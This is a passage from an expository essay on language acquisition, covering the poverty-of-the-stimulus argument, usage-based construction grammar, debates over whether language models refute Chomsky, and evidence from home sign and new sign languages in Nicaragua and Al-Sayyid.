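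The same reasoning is less controversial when applied to bees. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011), which Chomsky co-wrote, begins with an experiment on honeybees. Honeybees dance to show other bees the direction of food relative to the sun. Dyer and Dickinson let young bees forage only in the late afternoon. When the bees first went out on an overcast morning, they found the food and then danced correctly for a morning sun, on the opposite side of the sky from where they had always seen it. Their experience gave them no grounds for this, so part of the ability must have come from the bees themselves.

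For language, the standard example is the yes/no question. English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "will", "did" or "is", to the front. Here are two rules that a child might try:

- **Linear rule:** move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- **Structural rule:** move the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause.

| Statement | Linear rule | Structural rule |
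|---|---|---|
| The man will leave. | Will the man leave? | Will the man leave? |
| The man will say that he has left. | Will the man say that he has left? | Will the man say that he has left? |
| The man who did read the book will leave. | Did the man who read the book will leave? | Will the man who did read the book leave? |

The two rules give different results only in the last row, where the linear rule produces a sentence that no English speaker accepts. They differ only when another auxiliary comes before the main one, usually because the subject contains a clause, as in "the man who did read the book". Most sentences have shorter subjects, so most questions fit both rules.

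Chomsky thinks the linear rule is simpler. To apply it, a child needs only the words in order and a way to recognize auxiliaries. The structural rule requires the child to find the subject, which can be any length. If children learned by trying simple rules first, they should go through a stage of asking questions like "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Chomsky holds that they never do, and that a person could live much or all of their life without hearing a question that shows the linear rule is wrong.

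Berwick and colleagues think this description still understates what speakers know. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It can't mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?", although that is a sensible question. Similarly, the more natural meaning for "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" would be "Did the hiker who was lost keep walking in circles?" But English speakers understand it as asking whether somebody kept a hiker who had lost something, perhaps a contest, walking in circles. Speakers therefore know which meanings a string of words can't have, even when the missing meaning is more plausible. Producing all the right strings isn't enough to match this knowledge, and minimal pairs test only part of it because they compare strings.

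### What children do

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested whether children use the linear rule. In the first of three experiments, they had thirty children aged three to five ask yes/no questions. A typical instruction was "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". A child using the linear rule would ask "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Legate and Yang (2002) report in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* that none of the children made that error. The children made other mistakes, which Crain and Nakayama investigated in their second experiment.

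This is good evidence that three-year-olds don't use the linear rule, with two qualifications. The instruction contains the whole phrase "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse" in the right order, so a child could get that part right by repeating it. And because both auxiliaries are "is", if a child said "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", nobody could tell which one the child had put at the front.

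The experiment also can't show whether the rule is inborn. By the estimates given earlier, a child of three years and two months has already heard between 4 and 38 million words. Whether a child could learn the rule from that much speech depends on what the speech contains.

### How rare are the deciding questions?

Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, checked Chomsky's claim about missing evidence. They take no side on whether grammar is inborn, but they thought linguists had been repeating the claim for decades without testing it. They found deciding questions in every collection of text they tried. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the fifteenth question they came to was one ("How fundamental are the changes these events portend?"). Children meet such questions too. Blake's poem about the tiger contains "Did He who made the Lamb make thee?", an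 example they take from the linguist Geoffrey Sampson. In recordings of a girl named Nina, made when she was about two, an adult asks "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" The linear rule would have given "Where was the other dolly that in here is?" Questions with "where" or "what" count because they also move an auxiliary to the front.

They then estimated how many such questions a child hears. They used figures for American families on welfare, whose children heard the least speech in the study they drew on:

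- 10 million words by age three, at 4 words per utterance, makes 2.5 million utterances.
- About 30% of utterances are questions, which makes 750,000.
- If 1% of questions are deciding ones, the child hears 7,500 of them.

The 1% was preliminary, so Pullum and Scholz allowed that it might be ten times too high. That would leave 750, and they asked why that wouldn't be enough.

Legate and Yang replied that the estimate was far too high. The three examples from Nina's recordings all came from one of her 56 files, the one with the most deciding questions. Legate and Yang went through all 56, and through the recordings of a boy named Adam.

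| Child | Adult sentences | Questions | Deciding yes/no questions | Deciding questions with "where", "what" etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 0 | 14 |
| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 0 | 4 |

Even so, a few of the 18 are doubtful. In "What is the animal that says cockadoodledoo?", a child might take "what" to be the subject, in which case no word has moved.

To judge whether this is enough, Legate and Yang compared it with the evidence for something else that children learn at about the same age. Children learning English often leave out subjects until they are about three. Legate and Yang think children learn to stop doing this from sentences with an empty "there", such as "there's a cat", which make up about 1.2% of what adults say to them. Deciding questions are 40 times rarer, at 0.03% of the sentences in Nina's recordings, so Legate and Yang conclude that children can't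 be learning the structural rule from them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. At the rate in Nina's recordings, the 2.5 million utterances in Pullum and Scholz's estimate would contain about 750 deciding questions, the same figure they gave as their cautious alternative. The two sides still disagree about whether 750 examples, or about five a week for three years, are enough.

The comparison with "there" doesn't settle that, because it assumes that two choices which children get right at the same age need equally frequent evidence. It also relies on a theory about which sentences teach children to use subjects. Nearly every English sentence has a subject, and counting all of those as evidence would put the benchmark close to 100%. Still, Legate and Yang have shown that deciding questions are rare in speech to children, and that the plain yes/no kind is nearly absent.

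Both counts also leave out indirect evidence, since they include only direct positive evidence, the sentences that themselves show the rule. A child could instead learn from other sentences that "the man who did read the book" is a unit, since "he" can replace all of it, and then treat it as a unit in questions too. Researchers have since tested whether language models can do this when trained on as much language as a child hears.

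### Evidence that isn't there at all

Nativists, who hold that grammar is partly inborn, have stronger cases than the yes/no question. Even the deciding questions don't rule out a lax rule that lets speakers move *any* auxiliary to the front, because that rule allows both the good question and the bad one. To reject it, a child has to learn that the bad question isn't part of the language. Adults seldom correct children's grammar, and Pearl notes that children seem to ignore the explicit corrections they do get.

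In Dupre's example of such a gap, "Selim will sell his car" corresponds to the question "What will Selim sell?" A child might therefore expect "Selim will sell his car and his bike" to correspond to "What will Selim sell his car and?", but English speakers reject that question at once. It's hard to think of anything outside language that would teach a child that it's wrong.

A similar puzzle is that standard English doesn't allow "Who did they think that was available?" Linguists assume that children start with a broad rule about moving words like "who" and then have to learn the exceptions. Pullum and Scholz suggest that children may never form the broad rule. If they learn constructions piece by piece, they pick up "things that were available" because people say it, but not "think that was available", because nobody does. But children go beyond what they've heard all the time, so this answer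 needs to explain when they do and when they don't.

Children's mistakes are another source of evidence. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" normally means that Ted ordered neither. The word-for-word equivalent in Mandarin normally means that he left out at least one of the two. Yet young children learning Mandarin take it the English way, which they can't have got from their parents. The same is true of children learning Japanese, Russian and Turkish, whose parents also use the looser meaning.

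Starting with the strict reading would make sense as a learning strategy. A child who does so will eventually hear the sentence used about someone who did order the sushi, and can then correct the reading. But a child who wrongly starts with the loose reading will never be contradicted, because whenever Ted ordered neither dish, there was at least one he didn't order. So children seem to bring a bias to the task. Dupre thinks this bias looks specific to language, at least at first sight, but that seems doubtful, since avoiding guesses that no evidence could correct would be sensible in any kind of learning.

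### From a long list of rules to one operation

Nativists have proposed less and less inborn grammar. In Chomsky's early theories, a grammar was a large set of rules, many of them specific to one construction in one language. As Dupre describes it, the child had to know in advance which rules were possible, how to analyse sentences, and how to rank grammars against what it heard. Linguists soon decided that these theories allowed too many grammars to explain how children find the right one.

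The next theory, which Chomsky set out around 1981, divided universal grammar into principles and parameters. Principles hold in every language, so children don't have to learn them. Parameters are like switches. One determines whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese, and a child might set it after hearing a few simple sentences. Thirty independent two-way switches would allow 2³⁰ grammars, or about a billion, and a child could arrive at one of them by setting all thirty.

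This made it easy to explain how children learn language, but hard to explain how the ability evolved. If children are born with all the switches, the switches must have evolved, and human language is recent by biological standards. It's also hard to see how a switch for verb order would have helped anyone survive.

So in the 1990s Chomsky began what he calls the Minimalist Program, which tries to get by with a single operation, Merge. It combines two items into a set:

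Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}

Merge can combine words or sets that it has already built, so it can apply to its own results without limit. "Bob saw Al" is {Bob, {saw, Al}}, and "Al saw Bob" is {Al, {saw, Bob}}. Sets have no order, so the difference in meaning comes entirely from the grouping. On this theory, word order appears only when the speaker says the words one after another. An English speaker pronounces {saw, Al} with the verb first, while a Japanese speaker would put the verb last.

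Merge can also combine a set with something already inside it, which produces a second copy. Berwick and colleagues use this to explain questions. Merge first builds the equivalent of "eagles that fly can eat", then adds another copy of "can" at the top:

[can [[eagles that fly] [can eat]]]

The speaker pronounces only the higher copy, while the lower one shows that "can" goes with "eat". If grammar works like this, children don't need an instruction to avoid the linear rule, because an unordered set has no first auxiliary and so the rule can't be stated.

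This result is elegant, but Merge alone doesn't produce the right question. The set for "the man who did read the book will leave" contains two auxiliaries, and Merge could copy either. Berwick and colleagues have to add that only the auxiliary nearest the top of the structure moves, and that nothing can move out of a clause inside the subject. They leave open whether these principles are specific to language or follow from something more general, such as efficient computation. Not all nativists have accepted the change. Yang, for instance, keeps the parameters and proposes that children set them by statistical learning.

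A smaller inborn part is easier to square with evolution, but it makes the last step of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument harder to defend. A detailed rule about clauses inside subjects could hardly be for anything but language. Merge, however, puts two things together and treats the result as one, which people also do with brackets in arithmetic. If Merge turned out to be a general human ability, and the extra principles came from efficient computation, children would still bring a great deal to the task, but none of it would be specific to language. Dupre argues similarly, in discussing evolution, that the more of language researchers can trace to abilities with other uses, the more the nativist theory resembles its rivals.

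### A learner without universal grammar

The view predicts how a learner with general learning abilities but no universal grammar would behave. Such a learner would still have some inductive bias, since every learner needs one, and Dupre notes that neither side believes in blank slates any more. Suppose it gets the same sentences as a child, nearly all of which fit both rules for questions. If the linear rule is simpler for it, it should adopt that rule and ask "Did the man who read the book will leave?" If neither rule is simpler, some learners should adopt the linear rule and others the structural one, whereas children apparently all adopt the structural one. After enough questions like "What will Selim sell?", these learners should also start to accept "What will Selim sell his car and?"

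These predictions are about a learner who hears as much language as a child does. A billion sentences with the same mix as Nina's recordings would contain about 300,000 deciding questions, and Chomsky's argument doesn't imply that a learner would fail with that many.

If a learner of this kind succeeded on a child's input, general abilities would be enough to learn that rule, and nativists would have to base their case on other rules. If it failed, it might be because it lacks universal grammar, or because it lacks something else that children have, such as an idea of what the speaker is trying to say.

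A learner without universal grammar should also be able to learn languages that children can't, such as one in which speakers form a question by moving the third word to the front, whatever that word is. Chomsky has said that language models are learners of this kind.

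## The view that grammar is real structure learned from use

Usage-based linguists agree with Chomsky that sentences have phrases inside phrases, but disagree with him about where children get this structure. They think children build grammar from the language they hear by remembering, spotting patterns, drawing analogies and working out what other people are trying to do, all of which children also do outside language. The linguist Ronald Langacker coined the term "usage-based" in 1987, and the view's best-known defenders include the psychologist Michael Tomasello and the linguists Adele Goldberg and Joan Bybee.

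In this view, the basic unit is the construction, a pattern of words that speakers have learned to pair with a meaning or a use. "It drives me crazy", "the news drove him mad" and "this room drives me up the wall" are instances of one construction. It has a fixed part, "drive", and open slots for a person and for an expression meaning "mad". Someone who had only memorized those three sentences couldn't say "the drilling is driving the neighbours round the bend", and someone who knew only the ordinary meaning of "drive" would misunderstand it. A single word is a construction with no slots, while the pattern for a whole sentence may consist entirely of slots. So there is no sharp line between vocabulary, idioms and grammar, and children can learn all of them in the same way.

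### From "give me that" to "explain me that"

A toddler might start with "gimme that" as a single chunk, without knowing that it contains three words. Tomasello kept a diary of his daughter's early speech and found that she used most of her verbs in only one or two kinds of phrase, as though each verb had its own small grammar.

The child then hears "give me the ball", "give me the spoon" and "give me your hand". These differ in one place, so the child forms a pattern with a slot there: "give me [thing]". "Give Daddy the ball" opens another slot. "Show me [thing]" and "read me [thing]" develop separately, until the child notices what they have in common and reaches a pattern with no fixed words at all:

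[giver] [verb] [receiver] [thing]

This pattern has a meaning of its own. Most people have never heard "Priya drop-kicked me the remote", but they understand that Priya meant the remote to reach me. "Drop-kick" doesn't normally involve giving, so the sense of giving must come from the pattern. The slots can also hold whole phrases, as in "give [the boy who dropped his ice cream] [yours]", which is how one phrase ends up inside another.

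The finished pattern is too broad, though. "Explain me the rules" fits it, and anyone would understand it, but English speakers say "explain the rules to me". Adults seldom correct this sort of mistake. Goldberg's answer is that children learn what not to say from the regular use of an alternative, which she calls statistical preemption. Whenever someone says "explain the rules to me" in a situation where "explain me the rules" would have done just as well, the child gets a little evidence that the shorter form isn't available. Suppose that speakers would choose the shorter form on a share *r* of such occasions if the language allowed it. The chance of never hearing it in *n* occasions is then

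(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is a half, this falls to about 1 in 1,000 after ten occasions. If r is a tenth, it is still 35% after ten occasions but falls to 0.5% after fifty.

On this account, never having heard a phrase isn't enough evidence that it is wrong. A child who has never heard "drop-kicked me the remote" has probably never heard "drop-kicked the remote to me" either, and so has no reason to avoid the first phrase. This helps explain when children go beyond what they have heard and when they hold back.

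The same arithmetic applies to yes/no questions. All 14 deciding questions in Nina's recordings fit the structural rule. They are also compatible with a lax rule that lets speakers front any auxiliary, but if adults followed that rule and picked one of two auxiliaries at random, the chance that all 14 would fit the structural rule is 1 in 16,384. A child who kept track of these questions would have good reason to drop the lax rule.

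Preemption is a weaker explanation when the alternative is rare. English speakers reject "What will Selim sell his car and?", and the nearest alternative is something like "What will Selim sell along with his car?", which few children are likely to hear often. Usage-based linguists tend to explain such cases by limits on memory or by what it makes sense to ask about. These explanations are plausible for some of the cases, but such cases remain the hardest for the usage-based view to explain.

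Critics have also called explanations from frequency circular, since people use a pattern often only because it is the usual one. This objection seems right about how a community comes to share a pattern, but wrong about how a child learns it. Frequency can explain how a child learns to say "explain it to me", but to explain why English speakers settled on that form, a linguist has to look at the history of their conventions.

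### Languages that suit their learners

If children have only general abilities to work with, it may seem odd that they are so good at learning grammar. In 2008 the cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater proposed that languages have adapted to be learnable by human brains. A language survives only if each generation of children learns it, so patterns that children find hard tend to change or disappear. Children's guesses are usually right because earlier children, with the same kind of brain, made the same guesses. (Door handles are at a convenient height for adults, and nobody concludes that adults are born knowing where door handles are.)

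Christiansen and Chater also doubt that brains could have adapted to the details of grammar. A language can change its word order within centuries, much faster than natural selection usually works, so genes for a particular order would soon be useless. The argument is weaker for features that all languages have had from the start. If languages have always had phrases inside phrases, that feature would have been stable enough for genes to adapt to it.

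Even weak preferences among learners can make one word order much more common than another. Suppose that in each generation 5% of the communities with word order B switch to order A, and 1% of those with order A switch to B. The totals settle when A is five times as common as B, because equal numbers then switch each way. About 83% of communities then have order A, even though at least 95% of each group keep their order from one generation to the next. A linguist who saw only the 83% might suspect an inborn rule. Experimenters have found similar effects in chains of people who each learn an invented language from the person before.

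### Do language models refute Chomsky?

For a long time nobody could point to a general-purpose learner that had picked up most of a grammar from examples. Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (a 2024 chapter, first circulated in 2023) that such learners now exist. Language models produce grammatical text, though engineers didn't build in any of the principles that Chomsky's followers had called necessary. The models also memorize huge numbers of specific phrases, represent grammar and meaning together, and work with probabilities, much as usage-based linguists had proposed for people.

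Piantadosi thinks that a trained network is itself a theory of language. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. One formula can cover both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

Here r is distance. Fitting α to measurements amounts to choosing a theory, since a value near 0 favours the inverse-square law. Training a network does the same with billions of adjustable numbers, but it's far harder to work out which theory they express.

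Chomsky once objected that no one can learn the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds. Piantadosi replies that the parameters aren't independent, so a single sentence whose subject comes before its verb can shift millions of them at once.

In early 2023 Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, and it correctly moved the second "is" to the front. This shows that a network can learn the structural rule, but it does little to weaken the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because ChatGPT had seen far more language than any child hears. Piantadosi acknowledges that the gap is at least a few thousandfold, and predicts that small changes to the networks will close it.

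Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, think that gap is exactly what needs explaining. They compare language models to aeroplanes, which fly but teach us little about how birds fly. They also think that a scientific theory must offer an explanation people can interpret as well as good predictions, and that researchers need a separate theory of human language even to decide what to test in a model.

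Kodner and colleagues add that neural networks aren't blank slates. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers and one older design learned the hierarchical rule, while two others learned the linear rule. Since the data were the same, the difference must have come from the networks' inductive biases. Kodner and colleagues argue that if future models can learn from as little language as a child receives, it will be because of such biases, which they see as "some form of the Universal Grammar".

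In a postscript, Piantadosi accepts that "relatively unconstrained" would have been a better description than "unconstrained", but rejects the rest, arguing that a bias counts as Chomsky's universal grammar only if it is inborn, specific to language and roughly of the form Chomsky describes. Piantadosi has the stronger argument here. Engineers use Transformers for images as well as text, so a Transformer's bias toward hierarchy isn't specific to language, and if universal grammar included every helpful bias, everyone would accept that it exists.

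The two sides also disagree about what a theorem by Chater and Vitányi shows. They proved that an ideal learner could find the right grammar, among all those a computer could run, from correct sentences alone. Piantadosi takes this as evidence that learning doesn't need inborn restrictions. Kodner and colleagues point out that the ideal learner relies on calculations no computer can carry out, and that the proof sets no practical limit on how much data the learner needs. So the theorem refutes the claim that such learning is logically impossible, but it doesn't show that a child could do it.

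The linguist Roni Katzir replied to Piantadosi with an example similar to the Selim one. English speakers accept "the singer that Mary met and that John will ask Ed about". They reject it when "about" becomes "about the weather", because then only one half of the phrase has a gap for the singer. Katzir gave ChatGPT a similar pair, and it preferred the bad version. Asking a chatbot for its opinion is a poor test of grammar, as noted earlier, but Katzir and colleagues had also found that four other models failed on this pattern. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Katzir's objection doesn't depend on their continuing to fail, because it concerns what a learner gets from the same amount of language as a child.

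Katzir's other argument is about gaps in the world's languages. No known language has a word "gleeb" such that "gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers, although the verb "outnumber" expresses that idea. No known language has sound patterns that work like palindromes either. Piantadosi thinks that general limits on memory and learning could explain these gaps, and notes that children can learn mirror-image sequences in experiments. The experiments make an absolute ban on such patterns unlikely, but they don't explain why languages lack them.

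Some generative linguists (those in Chomsky's tradition) accept part of the criticism. Chesi (2024), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, recalls a 2013 meeting at which leading figures tried to list the field's open problems. After 16 talks they couldn't fit the problems into one consistent framework, because the assumptions behind one solution often contradicted those behind another. Chesi wants generative linguists to state their theories precisely enough to test on shared collections of sentences, as researchers already do with language models.

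### Inborn preferences without inborn prohibitions

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) take a position between Piantadosi and his critics. They think that language models have learned real grammatical structure and are "proofs of concept" for usage-based approaches, but that linguists still need theories of grammar to describe what the models have learned.

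Their main argument concerns inductive bias. Statisticians used to think that a learner must choose from a limited set of hypotheses, because a more flexible learner would memorize its data and do badly on anything new. As networks grow, their errors on new data do often fall and then rise, but in the 2010s researchers found that the errors can fall again if the networks keep growing. Very large networks can memorize all their data, yet their inductive bias tends to lead them to simple patterns that also work for new cases.

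Suppose one child can't consider the linear rule for questions at all, while another considers it but thinks the structural rule is 20 times more likely. Both will start with the structural rule. If they then hear an invented language in which each sentence is twice as likely under the linear rule, five sentences will shift the second child's odds from 20:1 in favor of the structural rule to 20:32, which puts the linear rule ahead. The first child will never adopt it. The two children behave alike on ordinary English, so the absence of linear mistakes can't show which kind of bias children have.

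*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say that they never meant to deny inborn biases, some of which may even be specific to language. They argue instead that the models are evidence against the idea that the necessary biases *must* be narrowly linguistic and absolute. This claim is more defensible than Piantadosi's, because an artificial learner can show that something isn't necessary without showing how children learn language.

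The commentators disagreed. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, urged linguists to accept the title's claim, even if it meant giving up old ideas about how to assess knowledge of language. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argued that the models do worse than formal theory at explaining both the character of human languages and the path children take in learning them. The difference in vocabulary growth between children and small models, described earlier, supports their second point.

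Bunzeck and colleagues objected that language models aren't truly usage-based, because they find patterns in text without interacting with anyone. Futrell and Mahowald largely agree, though they expect models that act as agents to come closer to being so. In Tomasello's account, children learn language by working out what a speaker intends as well as by finding patterns, and a network trained only on text tests only the pattern-finding. If the network failed to learn something, a child might still learn it through general abilities, because the child also understands the speaker's aims.

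### Can a language model be generative?

Other researchers think that language models fit generative theory quite well. Portelance and Jasbi (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, start from Chomsky's early definition of a grammar as a device that generates all the sentences of a language and nothing else. A language model could be such a device. Chomsky also wanted a grammar to give each sentence the right structure, such as the two groupings of "pancakes or bacon and eggs", and to explain how a child could arrive at that grammar. Portelance and Jasbi concede that large models fall well short of the last requirement.

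They also suggest using models in the Minimalist Program to find out how little universal grammar has to contain. If a general learner can acquire a rule from the kind of input children get, the rule needn't be inborn. Rules that such learners persistently fail to acquire are candidates for the inborn part. This plan is sensible, but a model might also fail to learn a rule because it learns without interaction, so failure alone can't show that the rule is inborn.

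McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, describes a way to build a generative theory into a network. McCoy and colleagues took a theory of which syllable patterns languages can have, generated many artificial languages that obeyed it, and trained a network to learn one after another. This training biased the network toward languages of that kind. It could then learn a new one from 100 examples, where a standard network needed 20,000, and it could handle words longer than any it had seen. It could still learn patterns that the theory forbids, but it needed far more data to do so.

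The experiment shows that the right expectations can reduce the data a learner needs by a factor of 200. Nativists have always said that such expectations reduce the data children need, but the experiment doesn't show that children are born with them, because the researchers chose them. Futrell and Mahowald therefore treat the idea that existing models succeed by generative means as a hypothesis to test. If a model with few built-in biases arrived at the structures that generative linguists proposed, they would call it a striking victory for the generative side.

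### Where the three views part

| | Convention (Lewis, Millikan) | Built-in grammar (Chomsky) | Usage-based (Tomasello, Goldberg, Bybee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What children learn | The words and rules that people around them keep to | Words, word endings and local choices such as verb order | Words, idioms and grammar, all as constructions |
| What is inborn | Left open | A language-specific limit on possible grammars, perhaps little more than Merge | General learning abilities and preferences |
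| What is arbitrary | Words, and any rule with an alternative that would have worked as well | Words and local choices, but not the core of grammar | Words and many constructions, within limits set by learning, memory and communication |
| What to expect of a model trained on text | It can learn conventions of form, but at most part of what words mean | On a child's quantity of text, it gets some rules wrong; it also learns languages that children couldn't | It learns common phrases and then general patterns, but may lack what children get from interaction |

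The convention view leaves open what is inborn, so it doesn't really compete with the other two views on learning. It conflicts with Chomsky's view on how many rules of grammar had a real alternative.

Nativists and usage-based linguists disagree about whether any of a child's inductive bias is specific to language, whether that bias excludes some grammars or only makes them harder to learn, and whether general abilities are enough to learn an adult's grammar from a child's input. Nativists also attribute the deepest similarities between languages to inborn limits, while Christiansen and Chater attribute them to the way generations of learners and speakers have shaped languages. The grammar of a new language would be useful evidence, because no such generations would have shaped it yet.

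## What new languages and the comparison of languages show

Some deaf children grow up with no language to copy. Their hearing parents don't sign, and the children can't make out speech even with hearing aids. They still communicate with their families, using gestures they largely invent. Researchers call these gestures home sign.

### Home sign in two countries

Goldin-Meadow and Mylander filmed four of these children in the United States and four in Taiwan as they played with their hearing mothers (*Spontaneous sign systems created by deaf children in two cultures*, 1998). The children were three or four years old, had never seen a sign language, and could say no more than an occasional word.

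Hearing people rarely string gestures together, but these children made sentences out of them, and the sentences had an order. To describe a mouse eating cheese and then going into a hole, the children would usually gesture "cheese" before "eat" and "mouse" before "go". In total, the eight children put the thing acted on before the action in 114 of 144 sentences, and whoever was moving before the movement in 78 of 93. David, an American child, was one exception, putting the thing acted on first in only 17 of 35 sentences.

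The children were also consistent about what they left out. They made a gesture for the cheese being eaten or the moving mouse more often than for the mouse that was eating, so a child who signed "boy hit" probably meant that somebody hit the boy. Linguists call a grammar ergative if it groups the moving mouse with the cheese rather than with the eating mouse. Some languages are ergative, but English and Mandarin aren't, so the children probably didn't learn the pattern from the speech around them.

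The American children didn't get their gesture order from their mothers either. Those mothers produced only two to five relevant gesture sentences each and showed no reliable order. The children also took the lead in combining several ideas in one sentence, as when a boy asked his mother to twist open a jar and blow a bubble so that he could clap it. In earlier recordings of the American families, such sentences made up more than 4% of the child's total in 18 of 20 sessions, but more than 4% of the mother's in only 6. The Taiwanese mothers did order their gestures much as their children did. Goldin-Meadow and Mylander think these mothers probably picked up the order from their children, since the American children arrived at the same patterns without help.

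*Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* (Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow, 2025) examines handshapes. When hearing people point at a toy, they often leave the other fingers half curled, because this doesn't change the meaning. They tend to take more care over a gesture with a fixed meaning, such as the raised finger for "don't do it". Four American home signers formed their hands equally clearly in both cases, and more clearly than their mothers did when pointing. Spoken languages are similar. English speakers, for example, keep "p" and "b" distinct whatever the word means. But the sample is small, and two coders agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a handshape was clear, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from gesture order.

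Home sign fits Chomsky's view well, because the children produced structure that nobody had shown them. Goldin-Meadow and Mylander call the shared patterns "innate", by which they mean that the patterns develop in very different surroundings. Patterns that are innate in this sense need not be specific to language. Usage-based linguists can say that the order of the children's gestures reflects how people think about events. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes experiments in which hearing adults who know no sign language convey events using only their hands. Their native language has little or no influence on the order of their gestures, so adults too seem to have preferences about order that don't come from the language they speak.

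The convention view explains less about home sign, which is hardly a convention. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* notes that hearing relatives use the gestures only with the deaf person. Some grammar can evidently exist with very little convention.

### Rolling down a hill in Nicaragua

Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other until 1977, when a special school in Managua expanded. A vocational school opened in 1981, and by then the two programmes had more than 200 deaf students. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success, but the students developed a sign language of their own. New children have learned it every year since, and by 2004 it had about 800 signers. Changes to its grammar start among children and spread to younger children but not to adults, so signers of different ages preserve different stages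 of the language.

*Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) compared 30 deaf signers, ten from each of three cohorts, with ten hearing Spanish speakers. All the deaf participants had started signing by the age of six. Each person watched a cartoon and retold the story to a peer, and the researchers looked at how they described movements such as rolling down a hill. A hand can show the manner (rolling) and the path (down) at once, by turning as it descends. Languages usually express the two separately, as English does in "rolling down".

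| Group | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers, gesturing as they talk | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort (joined before 1984) | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort (1984 to 1993) | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort (after 1993) | 38% | 73% |

(Some rows add up to more than 100% because a signer can do both in one expression.)

The signers can't have copied the split from the gestures around them, since the Spanish speakers never made it. It isn't an obvious improvement either, because "roll, descend" might mean that the cat rolled and then went down. Some signers in every cohort avoid this by signing "roll descend roll". Senghas and colleagues think that this puts one sign inside another, and that the result can serve as a unit in a longer sentence, as in "cat [roll descend roll]". If they're right, it is a phrase inside a phrase in a language that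 was then less than 30 years old. But they found only 15 examples that combined manner and path, and making a sign twice doesn't have to involve any grouping. Kocab, Senghas and colleagues (2023) studied the same language and give their conclusion in their title, *Potentially recursive structures emerge quickly when a new language community forms*. (A recursive structure has one instance of a rule inside another.)

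Age seems to matter. The first cohort began the language as children but had reached adolescence by the mid-1980s, and as adults they still mostly use the single movement. The second cohort, children who arrived in the mid-1980s, learned the language from them and changed it. Senghas and colleagues conclude that children can take signs apart and recombine them in ways that adolescents can't. But the second cohort also had an existing language to start from, which the first lacked, so age may not be the whole explanation.

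Other evidence does point to age. *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language* compares people who learned American Sign Language from birth with people who had no language until after early childhood. When late learners mentioned both the doer and the thing acted on, they didn't settle on a shared order, even though the language has one. *From Seed to System* also describes a deaf child whose parents had learned American Sign Language as older adolescents and weren't fully fluent. The child came to apply its grammar more consistently than they did. In experiments with small invented languages, children likewise make inconsistent patterns more regular, while adults generally don't.

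### How much takes a community, and how much takes time

Splitting a movement into a sequence seems to require other signers as well as a child's mind. Home signers in Turkey used a single movement for about half of the events that had both a manner and a path, and showed only the path in another 35% or so, according to *Simultaneous structures in sign languages*. They can express rolling and descending separately, but they don't usually string the two together.

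Even with a community, some grammar takes generations. In Al-Sayyid, a Bedouin village in southern Israel, a sign language began with four deaf siblings about 90 years before *The Body as Evidence for the Nature of Language* appeared. By then the village had about 4,000 people, of whom about 150 were deaf, and many of the hearing villagers signed too. The linguists who studied the language expected complex structure to appear very rapidly, because children had adults to learn from and universal grammar would do the rest. Instead they found that it grew slowly:

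- One of the original four siblings told a story mostly in single signs, with some pairs, and acted out much of the rest with his whole body.
- Older signers of the second generation used longer strings and moved their heads to separate a topic from what they said about it.
- Younger signers of the same generation added facial expressions that showed how one part of a sentence related to another.
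- A signer of the third generation used his hands, head, face and torso for different grammatical purposes at the same time.

This comparison relies on a handful of people, and the third-generation signer also knew Israeli Sign Language, which may have influenced him. But a similar delay appears in Central Taurus Sign Language, which is about 50 years old. *Thematic roles* reports that its first generation of signers had no consistent way to show who did what to whom, while the next two generations did. In Nicaragua, however, the first cohort already used word order to distinguish a living doer from a lifeless object.

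These delays are a problem for the older version of Chomsky's theory, in which children are born with a set of grammatical switches, because children in Al-Sayyid saw plenty of signing from which to set them. They are less of a problem for a nativist who believes only in Merge, which doesn't imply anything about how soon a language should develop verb agreement or grammatical facial expressions. Usage-based linguists expect grammar to build up slowly. Senghas and colleagues think their results conflict with one version of the usage-based view, which they cite Tomasello as holding. In that version, culture alone passes on the basic properties of language, and children's learning abilities never come to reflect them. The criticism of that version is fair, but breaking an event into parts and putting the parts in order could still be a general ability that is stronger in children.

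The convention view can explain why signers converge. Once most people sign "roll" before "descend", a newcomer has a reason to do the same. But any shared way of describing the movement would have satisfied Lewis's conditions, including the single gesture that everyone around the first signers was using. The preference for splitting the movement into parts has to come from the learners or from what the language is used for.

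### An alien language passed from person to person

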